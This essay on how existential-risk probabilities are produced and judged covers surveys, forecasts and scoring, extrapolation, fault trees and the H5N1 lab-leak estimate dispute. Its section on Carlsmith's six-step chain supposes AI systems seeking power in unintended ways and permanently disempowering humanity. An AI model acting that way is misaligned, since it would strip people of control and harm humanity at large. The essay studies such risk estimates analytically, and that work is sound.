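# Expert Judgment and Formal Forecasting of Existential Risks: What an Estimate Can Claim, With and Without a Stated Method

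## What a probability of catastrophe can mean

An existential risk estimate, such as "a 10% chance of extinction this century", gives the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Some estimates concern a lesser event, a global catastrophe, which forecasters often define as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Researchers have published estimates for artificial intelligence (AI), pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and other hazards. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, collected 67 estimates across 13 kinds of hazard. The methods ranged from opinion polls and philosophical arguments to counts of past events. Beard and colleagues complained that researchers in their field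 often kept citing badly made estimates when better ones existed.

Newspapers that report a probability of catastrophe usually give the percentage and little else. A figure of 10% can mean at least five different things.

### Five readings of one number

A probability of catastrophe may be one person's degree of belief. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Financial Express, in *‘AI could kill all humans’*, noted that this was his own view, not an official Anthropic figure. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has called 10% "not unreasonable", but according to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Personal estimates can also change as people repeat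 them. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributes a forecast of more than 10% by 2030 to an unnamed Anthropic "whistleblower". If this is Hubinger's estimate, the time frame was shortened from ten years to about four in the retelling.

A 10% may also be the middle answer in a survey. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* relays a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the median probability of "extinction or extreme disempowerment" was 10%. A quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, with some answers as high as 100%. The median does not show that the field as a whole believes the probability is 10%, and quoting it without the quartiles leaves out the more informative part.

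The number may also come from a model. For example, an analyst might assume that extinction has the same probability *h* in every year and that the years are independent. The probability over a century is then 1 − (1 − *h*)^100, which equals 10% when *h* is about 0.105%, or one chance in 950 per year. The arithmetic is certain, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the value of *h* and on the assumption that it stays constant.

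In this field, "model" can now also mean a large language model that generates forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, known for surveys and forecasting tournaments, introduced a dashboard of such forecasts in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In September 2026 the dashboard showed a 12.3% probability that, by 2100, a catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause would kill at least 10% of the population. This figure is the unweighted median of four systems' answers, so it resembles the result of a small survey more than the output of an equation. The answers also vary as they would in a survey, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for the same event by 2050.

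A fourth kind of 10% holds only under a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports an expert panel's answers from May and June of that year. The median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median was 2%. To get an overall probability, one must weight each conditional probability by the chance of its condition and add the results. Someone who gave both estimates and thought these two scenarios equally likely and the only ones possible would arrive at 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. The panel's median unconditional estimate was 5%, so quoting the 10% without its condition doubles the experts' estimate.

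The last possibility is a forecast in the strict sense. Someone has specified the event, the date and the rule for deciding whether the event happened, and intends to score the probability when the date arrives.

Even two probabilities of the same kind may concern events of very different size. In a study that MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative published in June 2026, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as more than one million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 2026). One million deaths is roughly an eight-hundredth of the toll that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was considering.

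### Frequency and degree of belief

An older question about what "probability" means underlies these five readings. On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in a reference class (the set of past cases the analyst counts) in which the outcome occurred. If 30 of 1,000 comparable ships sank within ten years, the probability of sinking within ten years is 3%. Insurers use this method, and it works well for them.

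Defining probability as observed frequency fails for events that happen at most once. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias, and a coin never tossed has no frequency at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) calls this the problem of the single case. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, therefore held that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning. Human extinction is an extreme single case. The count of past human extinctions is zero for every century so far, and it would stay zero until an extinction happened, however high the risk.

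On the second reading, a probability measures how confident someone is. In the classic definition, a person believes in an event to degree 0.1 if they would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 10 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if the event occurs. Such a ticket is odd for extinction, because nobody could collect the £1. The usual fix is to ask what price the person considers fair to both sides, whether or not anyone bets.

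Degrees of belief are subjective, but they have to be consistent with one another. Someone who gives 10% to extinction by AI this century and 8% to extinction from any cause has made a mistake, and an opponent could sell that person a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. Beliefs also have to change with evidence according to Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true to how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. If two people start at 1% and 20%, and both see evidence that is twice as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, they end at about 2% and 33%. In most sciences, evidence accumulates until the starting points hardly matter. Beard and colleagues observe that evidence about existential risk is sparse, so the starting points keep a disproportionate weight, which partly explains why informed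 people still disagree so widely.

In practice, the probability of an event that has never happened can only be read as a degree of belief, though frequencies still count as evidence. Geologists can estimate how often large asteroids strike the Earth, for example, and judgment is needed only to estimate how likely an impact is to kill everyone. Philosophers also interpret probability as a physical tendency of the situation, which could exist even in a single case, or as an objective measure of how far the evidence supports a claim. Either might correctly describe what an estimate is about, but neither provides another way to get the number, because no instrument measures a civilisation's tendency to end, and somebody still has to judge what the evidence supports.

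### Turning a warning into a forecast

Anyone with a degree of belief can put it into a risk assessment or into a forecast. A risk assessment is a judgment of how likely and how severe a harm is. It should name the harm and give some idea of both quantities, whose product is the usual measure of risk, but its author need not word it so that events can prove it right or wrong. "High likelihood, catastrophic severity" is a legitimate risk assessment. A forecast has to contain more:

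- an event with a threshold, so that two strangers would agree whether it had occurred;
- a date by which it must occur;
- any condition on which the probability depends, with the understanding that the forecast lapses if the condition fails;
- resolution criteria, the written rules that settle doubtful cases and name the source of the facts;
- a probability.

Harford illustrates the problem with vague forecasts using a sentence about an invented country: "The economy of Ruritania may soon be facing a currency crisis". It sounds expert, but no one could check it, because "crisis" and "soon" are undefined and "may" is compatible with any outcome. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades testing experts' predictions, tied such statements to an objective measure and a deadline.

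"AI may soon cause a disaster" can be made testable in the same way. One version, with a probability chosen only for illustration, is: "There is a 20% probability that a single event between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030 will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage, and that an official investigation published by the end of 2031 will identify the action of an AI system as a direct cause." The Forecasting Research Institute used the same thresholds for deaths and damage when it asked its panel about a major AI-driven harm by 2050, and the median expert gave a probability of 62%. The requirement for an official investigation is especially important because people will agree on a death toll long before they agree on whether AI was to blame.

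Precise resolution criteria can exclude events that seem to fit the question. The same panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered a suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Many people would say this was what the question was about, but the models were already out and the criterion required a restriction on release, so the institute did not count it. A forecast can therefore be scored as wrong even though something close to the predicted event happened, or scored as right when nothing like it did. Questions that can be resolved clearly also tend to be less important. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* says that rigorous resolution of the most policy-relevant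 questions "may take decades".

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts can be graded once their outcomes are known. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% probability happens. Observed frequencies can therefore test degrees of belief, but only across a forecaster's whole record. A single forecast cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated, because if an event given 10% happens, it may be the one in ten that calibration predicts.

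A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* cite a stronger version of this objection, that one set of probabilities can be better calibrated than a second set even when the second gives a higher probability to everything true and a lower one to everything false.

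Forecasters therefore also use a scoring rule, a formula that grades each probability against the outcome. The commonest is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no event it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Three forecasts show how it behaves:

| Stated probability | Outcome | Brier score |
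|---|---|---|
| 70% | happened | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| 10% | did not happen | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 20% | happened | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 |

The average is 0.74 ÷ 3, or about 0.247. A person who knew nothing and wrote 50% every time would have scored 0.25. One surprise nearly cancelled the benefit of two sensible forecasts, which is why three questions are too few to judge a forecaster.

The Brier score is proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If someone believes the probability is *q* and announces *p*, the score they should expect is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. Their announcement doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating for attention or adjusting an estimate to seem respectable therefore worsens the expected score, provided that the forecast is eventually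 scored.

### Three obstacles peculiar to extinction

That proviso fails for extinction, and scoring is only part of the problem. Volcanologists have a record of past eruptions, even if they dispute the dates, but there are no past cases of human extinction. An estimate has to rest on smaller disasters, a theory of how a disaster could grow, or judgment, and each of these brings in assumptions that we cannot check against the record.

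If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecast. Harford remarks drily that setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" as a tactic here. Survival, the only outcome people can observe, also barely separates the rival estimates. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If humanity is still there in 2100, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.000001, and both look excellent. The first forecaster had given survival a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so survival is only 1.11 times as probable on the second view as on the first. After seventy-odd years of waiting, a judge who began undecided would favour the second forecaster by only about 53 to 47. Questions about smaller losses, which people do live to observe, are the obvious substitute, but how well they can stand in for questions about extinction is also in doubt.

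An estimate can also change the risk it describes. People who believe a high estimate may act on it and so prevent the catastrophe. Beard and colleagues note that risk analysts in many fields face this problem. They read every estimate as assuming "business as usual", meaning that people continue to reduce the risk about as much as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect that this assumption overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and policy, but they allow that economic development may increase the risk by making global systems more fragile.

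Forecasters do not all follow that convention. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, some of those who doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Their low estimates already assume a government response, so it would be a mistake to cite them as a reason for governments not to respond. A reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell this. Forecasters whose estimates are meant to inform policy should state what they assume people will do. If they leave this out of an extinction estimate, it is especially hard to correct later, because survival looks the same whether the danger never existed or someone averted it.

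### Traceable, tested, useful

Disputes about these numbers often conflate three separate questions. One is whether an outsider can trace the estimate from its inputs to the final figure. With the century-long model above, anyone can see *h*, redo the calculation and object to the assumption that *h* is constant. Hubinger's ">10%" can't be traced this way, though it may still be the better estimate.

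Even a fully documented estimate can fail if no one has tested its method against outcomes. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* mainly argues that these probabilities, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast people meet, are "not the result of a validated model or method". The essay's critics have to show either that some relevant test exists or that a decision-maker can reasonably act without one.

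An accurate probability is not necessarily useful. Harford retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a mainframe computer company whose strategists carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but the company needed to know whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles, which the forecast did not cover. Conversely, a rough and untested probability may be enough for a decision if every value in its plausible range favours the same action.

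## Deriving a probability from records, models and chains of events

An analyst can estimate the probability of a catastrophe without first asking experts for it. If similar events have happened before, the analyst can count them. If only smaller ones have happened, the analyst can fit a curve to their sizes and extend it to the size that matters. For an event with no close precedent, analysts usually split it into steps, estimate a probability for each and multiply. All three methods produce a calculation that others can repeat. They also depend on judgment, which is easier to overlook here than in an opinion survey because it goes into choosing the data and the equation.

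### Counting past events

A frequency estimate needs a record that is long compared with the gap between events, and some reason to think the process behind them has not changed. Asteroid impacts meet both requirements fairly well. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) quotes an annual chance of one in 10 million for an extinction-level impact, which at a constant rate is one in 100,000 per century.

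A short record can mislead. Beard and colleagues imagine asteroids of a certain size that strike with a probability of 0.004 per year. The chance of no strike in a century is 0.996^100, or about 67%, so most hundred-year records would contain no strike, and people relying on them might put the risk at zero. Counting near misses, as the risk modeller Gordon Woo recommends, would give them a better estimate. Ignoring gravity, an asteroid that passes inside the Moon's orbit at random has about one chance in 3,600 of hitting the Earth, because the Earth's disc covers that share of the area inside the orbit. Astronomers who saw 15 such passages a year could infer an impact rate of about 0.004 per year without waiting for an impact.

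Even a long record omits the worst events, however likely they were, because people can only compile records on a planet where nothing has wiped out their ancestors. Researchers call this gap an "anthropic shadow", and Beard and colleagues note that most estimates ignore it.

Geological evidence also needs interpretation. Researchers on existential risk often cite Robert Decker's estimate for supervolcanic eruptions, but many volcanologists consider it pessimistic. Jeffrey Love compared his own estimate for solar storms as strong as the Carrington event of 1859 with another researcher's, and concluded only that such a storm was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

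The choice of reference class can matter more than any of this. A virus laboratory in Rotterdam belongs to the classes of high-containment laboratories, virus laboratories, Dutch laboratories and laboratories that use sealed cabinets, and each class has its own accident rate. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer accidents, sometimes none, and no formula determines where to stop narrowing. The difficulty may be worse for some hazards. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor claim that extinction by AI has no reference class.

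### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Wars and epidemics have killed millions of people but never everyone. To get from the record to the unprecedented case, an analyst assumes that the death tolls follow a known distribution. A common choice is a power law, under which the share of events with a toll of at least *x* is

P(toll ≥ *x*) = (*x*/*m*)^(−*a*),

where *m* is the smallest toll in the data and *a* sets how quickly large events become rare. Lewis Fry Richardson noticed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars roughly follow such a curve. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed one for deaths from biological weapons in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017).

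The method needs enough events to estimate *a*, and there are rarely enough catastrophes on record. Suppose that 20 events have each killed at least a million people and the best estimate of *a* is 0.7. An event that kills eight billion is 8,000 times larger than the minimum, so the formula implies that 0.19% of these events would be that large. But with only 20 events, the usual 95% range for *a* runs from about 0.4 to 1. The share of events that kill everyone could then be anywhere from 2.7% down to about 0.01%, a range that spans a factor of more than 200.

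That calculation assumes a power law. An actuarial study of influenza pandemics that Beard and colleagues cite used an exponential distribution instead, in which large death tolls become rare much faster. If the average toll were 10 million, an exponential distribution would make eight billion deaths practically impossible. Both distributions may fit the small events fairly well, and the analyst has no large events to help choose between them.

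An extrapolation also assumes that past conditions will continue. David Manheim, who has studied pandemic risk, points out that air travel, megacities and factory farms may have made severe epidemics more likely than history implies. Safety standards in laboratories have generally risen, which tends to make them less likely.

### Multiplying along a chain

When even small versions of an event are scarce, analysts use the rule for joint probabilities:

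P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Each factor must be estimated on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened, or the product will usually be wrong. Martin Hellman, an engineer, multiplied four such factors to estimate the probability of a nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He could draw on history for the frequency of crises, but had to judge how they might escalate. Beard and colleagues complain that he openly selected his evidence so as not to seem "alarmist".

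A fault tree extends the idea to several routes. The analyst works backwards from the disaster, multiplying probabilities where several failures must coincide and adding them, with a correction for overlap, where any one would be enough. Anthony Barrett and colleagues used this method for accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Rowe and Beard give the group's 90% range as 0.001% to 7% per year. If those rates held for a century, the low end would mean a 0.1% chance of war and the high end a near certainty. Rowe and Beard conclude that the risk can't be ignored, because the high end is so high, although some readers take so wide a range as a sign that it can be.

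Multiplying the low ends of several independent ranges, and then the high ends, exaggerates the uncertainty in the result. If three independent inputs each have a 5% chance of lying below their estimated range, all three will do so only once in 8,000 cases. Treating steps as independent when one hidden cause could make several fail together can understate the uncertainty. Bayesian networks can represent such links, but someone has to supply a table of conditional probabilities for every step.

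### How reviewers have graded the methods

Beard and colleagues graded ten families of methods, from very low to high, on four criteria: rigour (how well the method uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles and reports what researchers do not know), accessibility (whether a small research group could apply it) and utility (whether the result would help people set policy).

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
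|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgment | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
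| Weighted averages of opinion | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method is best on every criterion, and the ones that are easiest to apply tend to score badly on the others. The best scores for quality went to large models that specialists had built for other purposes, such as climate models and astronomers' models of near-Earth objects. But their builders mostly did not design them for catastrophes, so an extreme result may reflect a real danger or a fault in the model.

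The philosophical arguments use almost no evidence about particular hazards. The best known is the doomsday argument. One version treats the present as a random moment in human history, which gives a 2.5% chance that we live in the last fortieth of it. If humans have existed for 200,000 years, being in the last fortieth would mean that less than about 5,100 years remain, so Richard Gott calculated a 2.5% chance of extinction within that period. Another version gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century. Beard and colleagues still see a modest use for these arguments as starting points for Bayesian updating.

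They found that 45% of their sources relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to models, data or analytical arguments, including every source on AI. Their grades are also opinions, because they call the assessment informal and nobody has outcome data to show whether a "medium" method predicts catastrophes better than a "low" one.

Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, had already compared seven methods on a longer list of criteria. The list included effort, transparency, credibility with policymakers and, unlike the later review's list, accuracy in other contexts. They judged that none of the existing estimates of extinction risk used a rigorous method suited to the task. Some of the methods they compared, such as evidential reasoning, remain unusual. An assessor using evidential reasoning might decide that human adaptability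 supports survival for a thousand years to degree 30% and extinction to degree 10%, and leave the other 60% uncommitted because the evidence does not support either outcome any further.

The two reviews disagree about whether to combine methods. Tonn and Stiefel recommend combining them and showing all the results to a panel before its members give an overall probability. Beard and colleagues object that this would merge quite different perspectives into one, lose information and discourage researchers by making the work harder. They would prefer each group to choose a method that suits its purpose and apply it well. They also warn that "clarity does not imply objectivity", particularly with simple models, and their most extreme example is a dispute about influenza.

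### The dispute over laboratory-made influenza

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 has killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but does not pass easily from person to person. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for such experiments after safety lapses at its own laboratories.

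*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and offered an illustrative calculation. American records showed four infections of workers in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. In published models, the chance that one such infection would spread widely ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this work.

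Lipsitch and Inglesby then multiplied the share of people a pandemic might infect (24% to 38%) by a world population of seven billion and a fatality rate of 1% to 60%. They first reported a result of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, which *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected two months later to 20 million to 1.6 billion. Because they had published their inputs, any reader could have found the error by redoing the multiplication.

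Fouchier heard the figures at a symposium that December and responded, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense" (Rozell, *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, 2015). A few weeks later, he published his own estimate in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), using the same two-step model and the same American records but adjusting the inputs for his own laboratory. He concluded that an infection there would spread to others less than once every 33 billion years.

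Per laboratory-year, his estimate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The gap breaks down as follows.

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses: none, entered as "less than one", instead of four | 4 | US records |
| Ten workers have access, against an average of 34 | 3.4 | Staff numbers |
| Sealed cabinets, training, work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
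| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | 65% efficacy in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | 80% efficacy |
| Infected staff shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, with supporting studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | About 100 contacts reduced to one or none |
| Virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 | Assumption, from ferret experiments |

The first five changes lower the chance of an infection about 2,000-fold, and the last three lower the chance of onward spread 20,000-fold. Most of the gap comes from three round numbers (10, 100 and 100). Without them, the two estimates would differ by a factor of about 400.

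In their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 arbitrary and saw no data behind the quarantine factor. They thought that drugs and vaccines would reduce shedding by a factor of five to eight, even if they worked and staff used them promptly. They also accused Fouchier of counting some protection twice, because the laboratories in the American records already used vaccines and prompt treatment against many of their pathogens.

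Fouchier's treatment of the absence of virus infections was a statistical mistake, because seeing no events in *n* years does not show that the rate is below 1/*n*. If the true annual rate is *r*, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% only when *rn* reaches 3. The 95% upper limit is therefore 3/*n*. For 2,044 laboratory-years this is 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. Even this limit is too low, since the 2,044 years include laboratories that worked on bacteria or operated at other safety levels. Fouchier conceded that the denominator was too large.

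The records are even less informative about onward spread. In *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013), Stefano Merler and colleagues note that none of the 11 laboratory infections in US reports from 2004 to 2010 passed to anyone else. By the same rule, that is compatible with any probability of onward spread up to roughly a quarter, a range that includes both Lipsitch and Inglesby's 5% and Fouchier's 0.003%.

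The two sides also disagreed about the reference class. Fouchier wanted a class of laboratories similar to his own. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that they knew of no evidence that virus laboratories have fewer accidents than bacterial ones, and that accidental infections had occurred in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and Britain. They also cited three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff took dangerous material out of containment because they believed it was harmless. Rozell explains that Fouchier considered such accidents irrelevant because they had caused no infections, involved other pathogens or happened in less secure laboratories. His critics saw them as evidence that the procedures his estimate relied on can fail.

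Fouchier's estimate is weakest where several of his safeguards could fail together. Quarantine and antiviral drugs both work only if somebody notices the exposure, and Rozell cites an estimate that 5% to 15% of escapes would go undetected. If quarantine reduces spread a hundredfold after detected escapes and has no effect after undetected ones, the average reduction at 5% undetected is 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 17-fold. At 15% it is about sixfold. Stricter quarantine would hardly raise these figures, because most of the remaining spread comes from undetected escapes.

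Fouchier had a point about his laboratory's precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby had listed extra precautions as one reason their figure might be too high. In their reply, they agreed that an assessment should allow for the precautions, but they wanted impartial assessors to decide by how much. Neither side could claim to be impartial, since Fouchier ran the experiments and his critics had already publicly opposed them.

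Researchers repeatedly disputed who had to justify a number when no data existed. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, multiplied a 0.03% chance of an infection in the community by a 10% chance of a pandemic to get 0.003%. Fouchier answered in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015) that Klotz had given no scientific justification for how to adjust the numbers. Lipsitch and Inglesby had made much the same complaint about Fouchier's factors.

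Rozell doubted that a formal analysis would settle the matter, but thought it might at least give the parties a common language, since some calculated risk per laboratory and others per worker. The two are easy to confuse. Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* gives 0.0000000003% as Fouchier's estimate of the yearly odds for a laboratory, but Fouchier had calculated that figure for one worker, and his laboratory had ten.

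An independent analysis that the US government commissioned from Gryphon Scientific put the chance that a laboratory infection would lead to a pandemic at about one in 250, according to Undark. That is a twelfth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure and more than a hundred times Fouchier's highest. Rocco Casagrande, who co-wrote the analysis, said that his team had explained in the report why estimating the absolute risk was "a bad idea". Millett and Snyder-Beattie took a range of 0.002% to 0.1% per year from the report, doubled it to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover research outside the United States. Their result, 0.016% to 0.8% per year, depends on those two assumptions as well as on a number that its producers distrusted.

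### Carlsmith's six steps

There are no laboratory-years to count for AI, so the probability of each step has to come from judgment. The best-known example is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered systems that can outperform people at important tasks, make plans and understand their own position in the world. He estimated the probability of each step assuming that the previous steps had occurred.

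| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
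| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5%. Few people could say whether their confidence in one of these steps is 55% or 65%, yet small errors compound if they are all in the same direction. Lowering every factor by ten percentage points gives about 1.6%, and raising every factor by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, gives about 12.7%.

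In 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't give new probabilities for the individual steps, so readers couldn't tell which ones he had changed.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that this format pushes the estimate down. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, so each additional step lowers the final probability even if it adds no real obstacle. Six steps at 90% give 53%, and ten give 35%. People may also estimate a later step without fully taking into account that the earlier ones have happened. For example, if a misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, people's defences have proved weaker than expected, which should raise the probability of the next step. A chain also covers only one route to the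 disaster, and other routes would add to the total probability.

People also have the opposite bias. They often judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, which is impossible, and writing down the steps corrects this. Which bias is stronger probably varies with the chain and the author. An author can test an estimate by estimating the same event again with two or three broad steps. If the answer is much higher, the author can check whether any of the original factors was too low or the short version skipped an obstacle.

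*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies a chain to harm that can be observed sooner. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, it multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds and the damage it does. Expert panels supply many of the inputs as ranges, and a computer repeatedly draws values from them to produce a distribution of total damage. If the model implies a tenfold rise in losses and none appears, the modellers have a reason to look for the faulty input, a check that isn't available for Carlsmith's last two steps.

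### Allowing for a faulty argument

A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the calculation is right. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) how much this matters when the answer is very small. They were interested in arguments like those of physicists who had concluded that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

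P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious error, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, and making the calculation more precise would not reduce it.

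This applies to Fouchier's result. His upper figure for his laboratory was about 3 in 100 billion per year, or once in 33 billion years. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his argument fails, perhaps because someone carries a mislabelled vial out of the building, and that the annual risk is then 0.01%, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The total risk would be one in a million per year, more than 30,000 times his figure. To defend his figure, he would need to be almost certain that he had overlooked nothing.

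The correction's new inputs, P(not A) and P(X|not A), are again matters of judgment, and a critic who picks large enough values can make any reassurance look worthless. The correction also has much less effect on estimates that are already high. If Carlsmith's argument had a 10% chance of being wrong and the risk were then 20%, his 5% estimate would become 6.5%.

Publishing an explicit model lets people find where they disagree, though it does not make the answer objective. Readers can trace most of the 40-million-fold gap between Fouchier's estimate and his critics' to disagreements about how much virus a vaccinated worker sheds, how well quarantine works and how often an exposure goes unnoticed. Some of these can be measured, and Casagrande's team has since begun to observe how often people spill material or forget to wash their hands before leaving a laboratory. Until such studies produce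 usable rates, a factor of 10 or 100 entered for a safety measure is still an opinion.

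## Putting the question to experts

Fouchier and his critics chose their factors of 10 and 100 without an agreed procedure. Expert elicitation provides one. The organisers fix the event, its date and any conditions, invite a panel, and give every member the same evidence. Each expert privately writes down estimates and reasons, discusses them with the others, and then privately gives a final answer. Researchers call this structured expert judgment when a written protocol also specifies how to choose the experts and combine their answers.

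The procedure can remove some causes of disagreement, such as two people having different events in mind, but it doesn't give the experts knowledge they lack.

### Wording the question

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". If AI systems ended up running the economy and most governments while people lived long and comfortable lives, one respondent might count that as severe disempowerment and another might not. Their answers could therefore differ tenfold even if they expect the same future.

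Answers can also depend on whether people give them as percentages or as odds. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduced the results of a 2022 tournament, pointed to the institute's survey of the public. In that survey, estimates of the risk of extinction were six orders of magnitude lower when given as odds than when given as percentages. A difference of that size would turn 5% into one in 20 million.

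The same reader thought that many people want to express "possible, but extremely unlikely" and choose whatever number feels small in the format they are given. To this reader, 0.1% felt low and one in a thousand felt high, although they are equal. Another reader suspected that the examples of very unlikely events had affected people's answers more than the odds format had. To separate the two effects, this reader proposed giving some people percentages with examples of very unlikely events, such as 0.0003% for being killed by lightning, and others odds with everyday examples, such as one in six for rolling a five.

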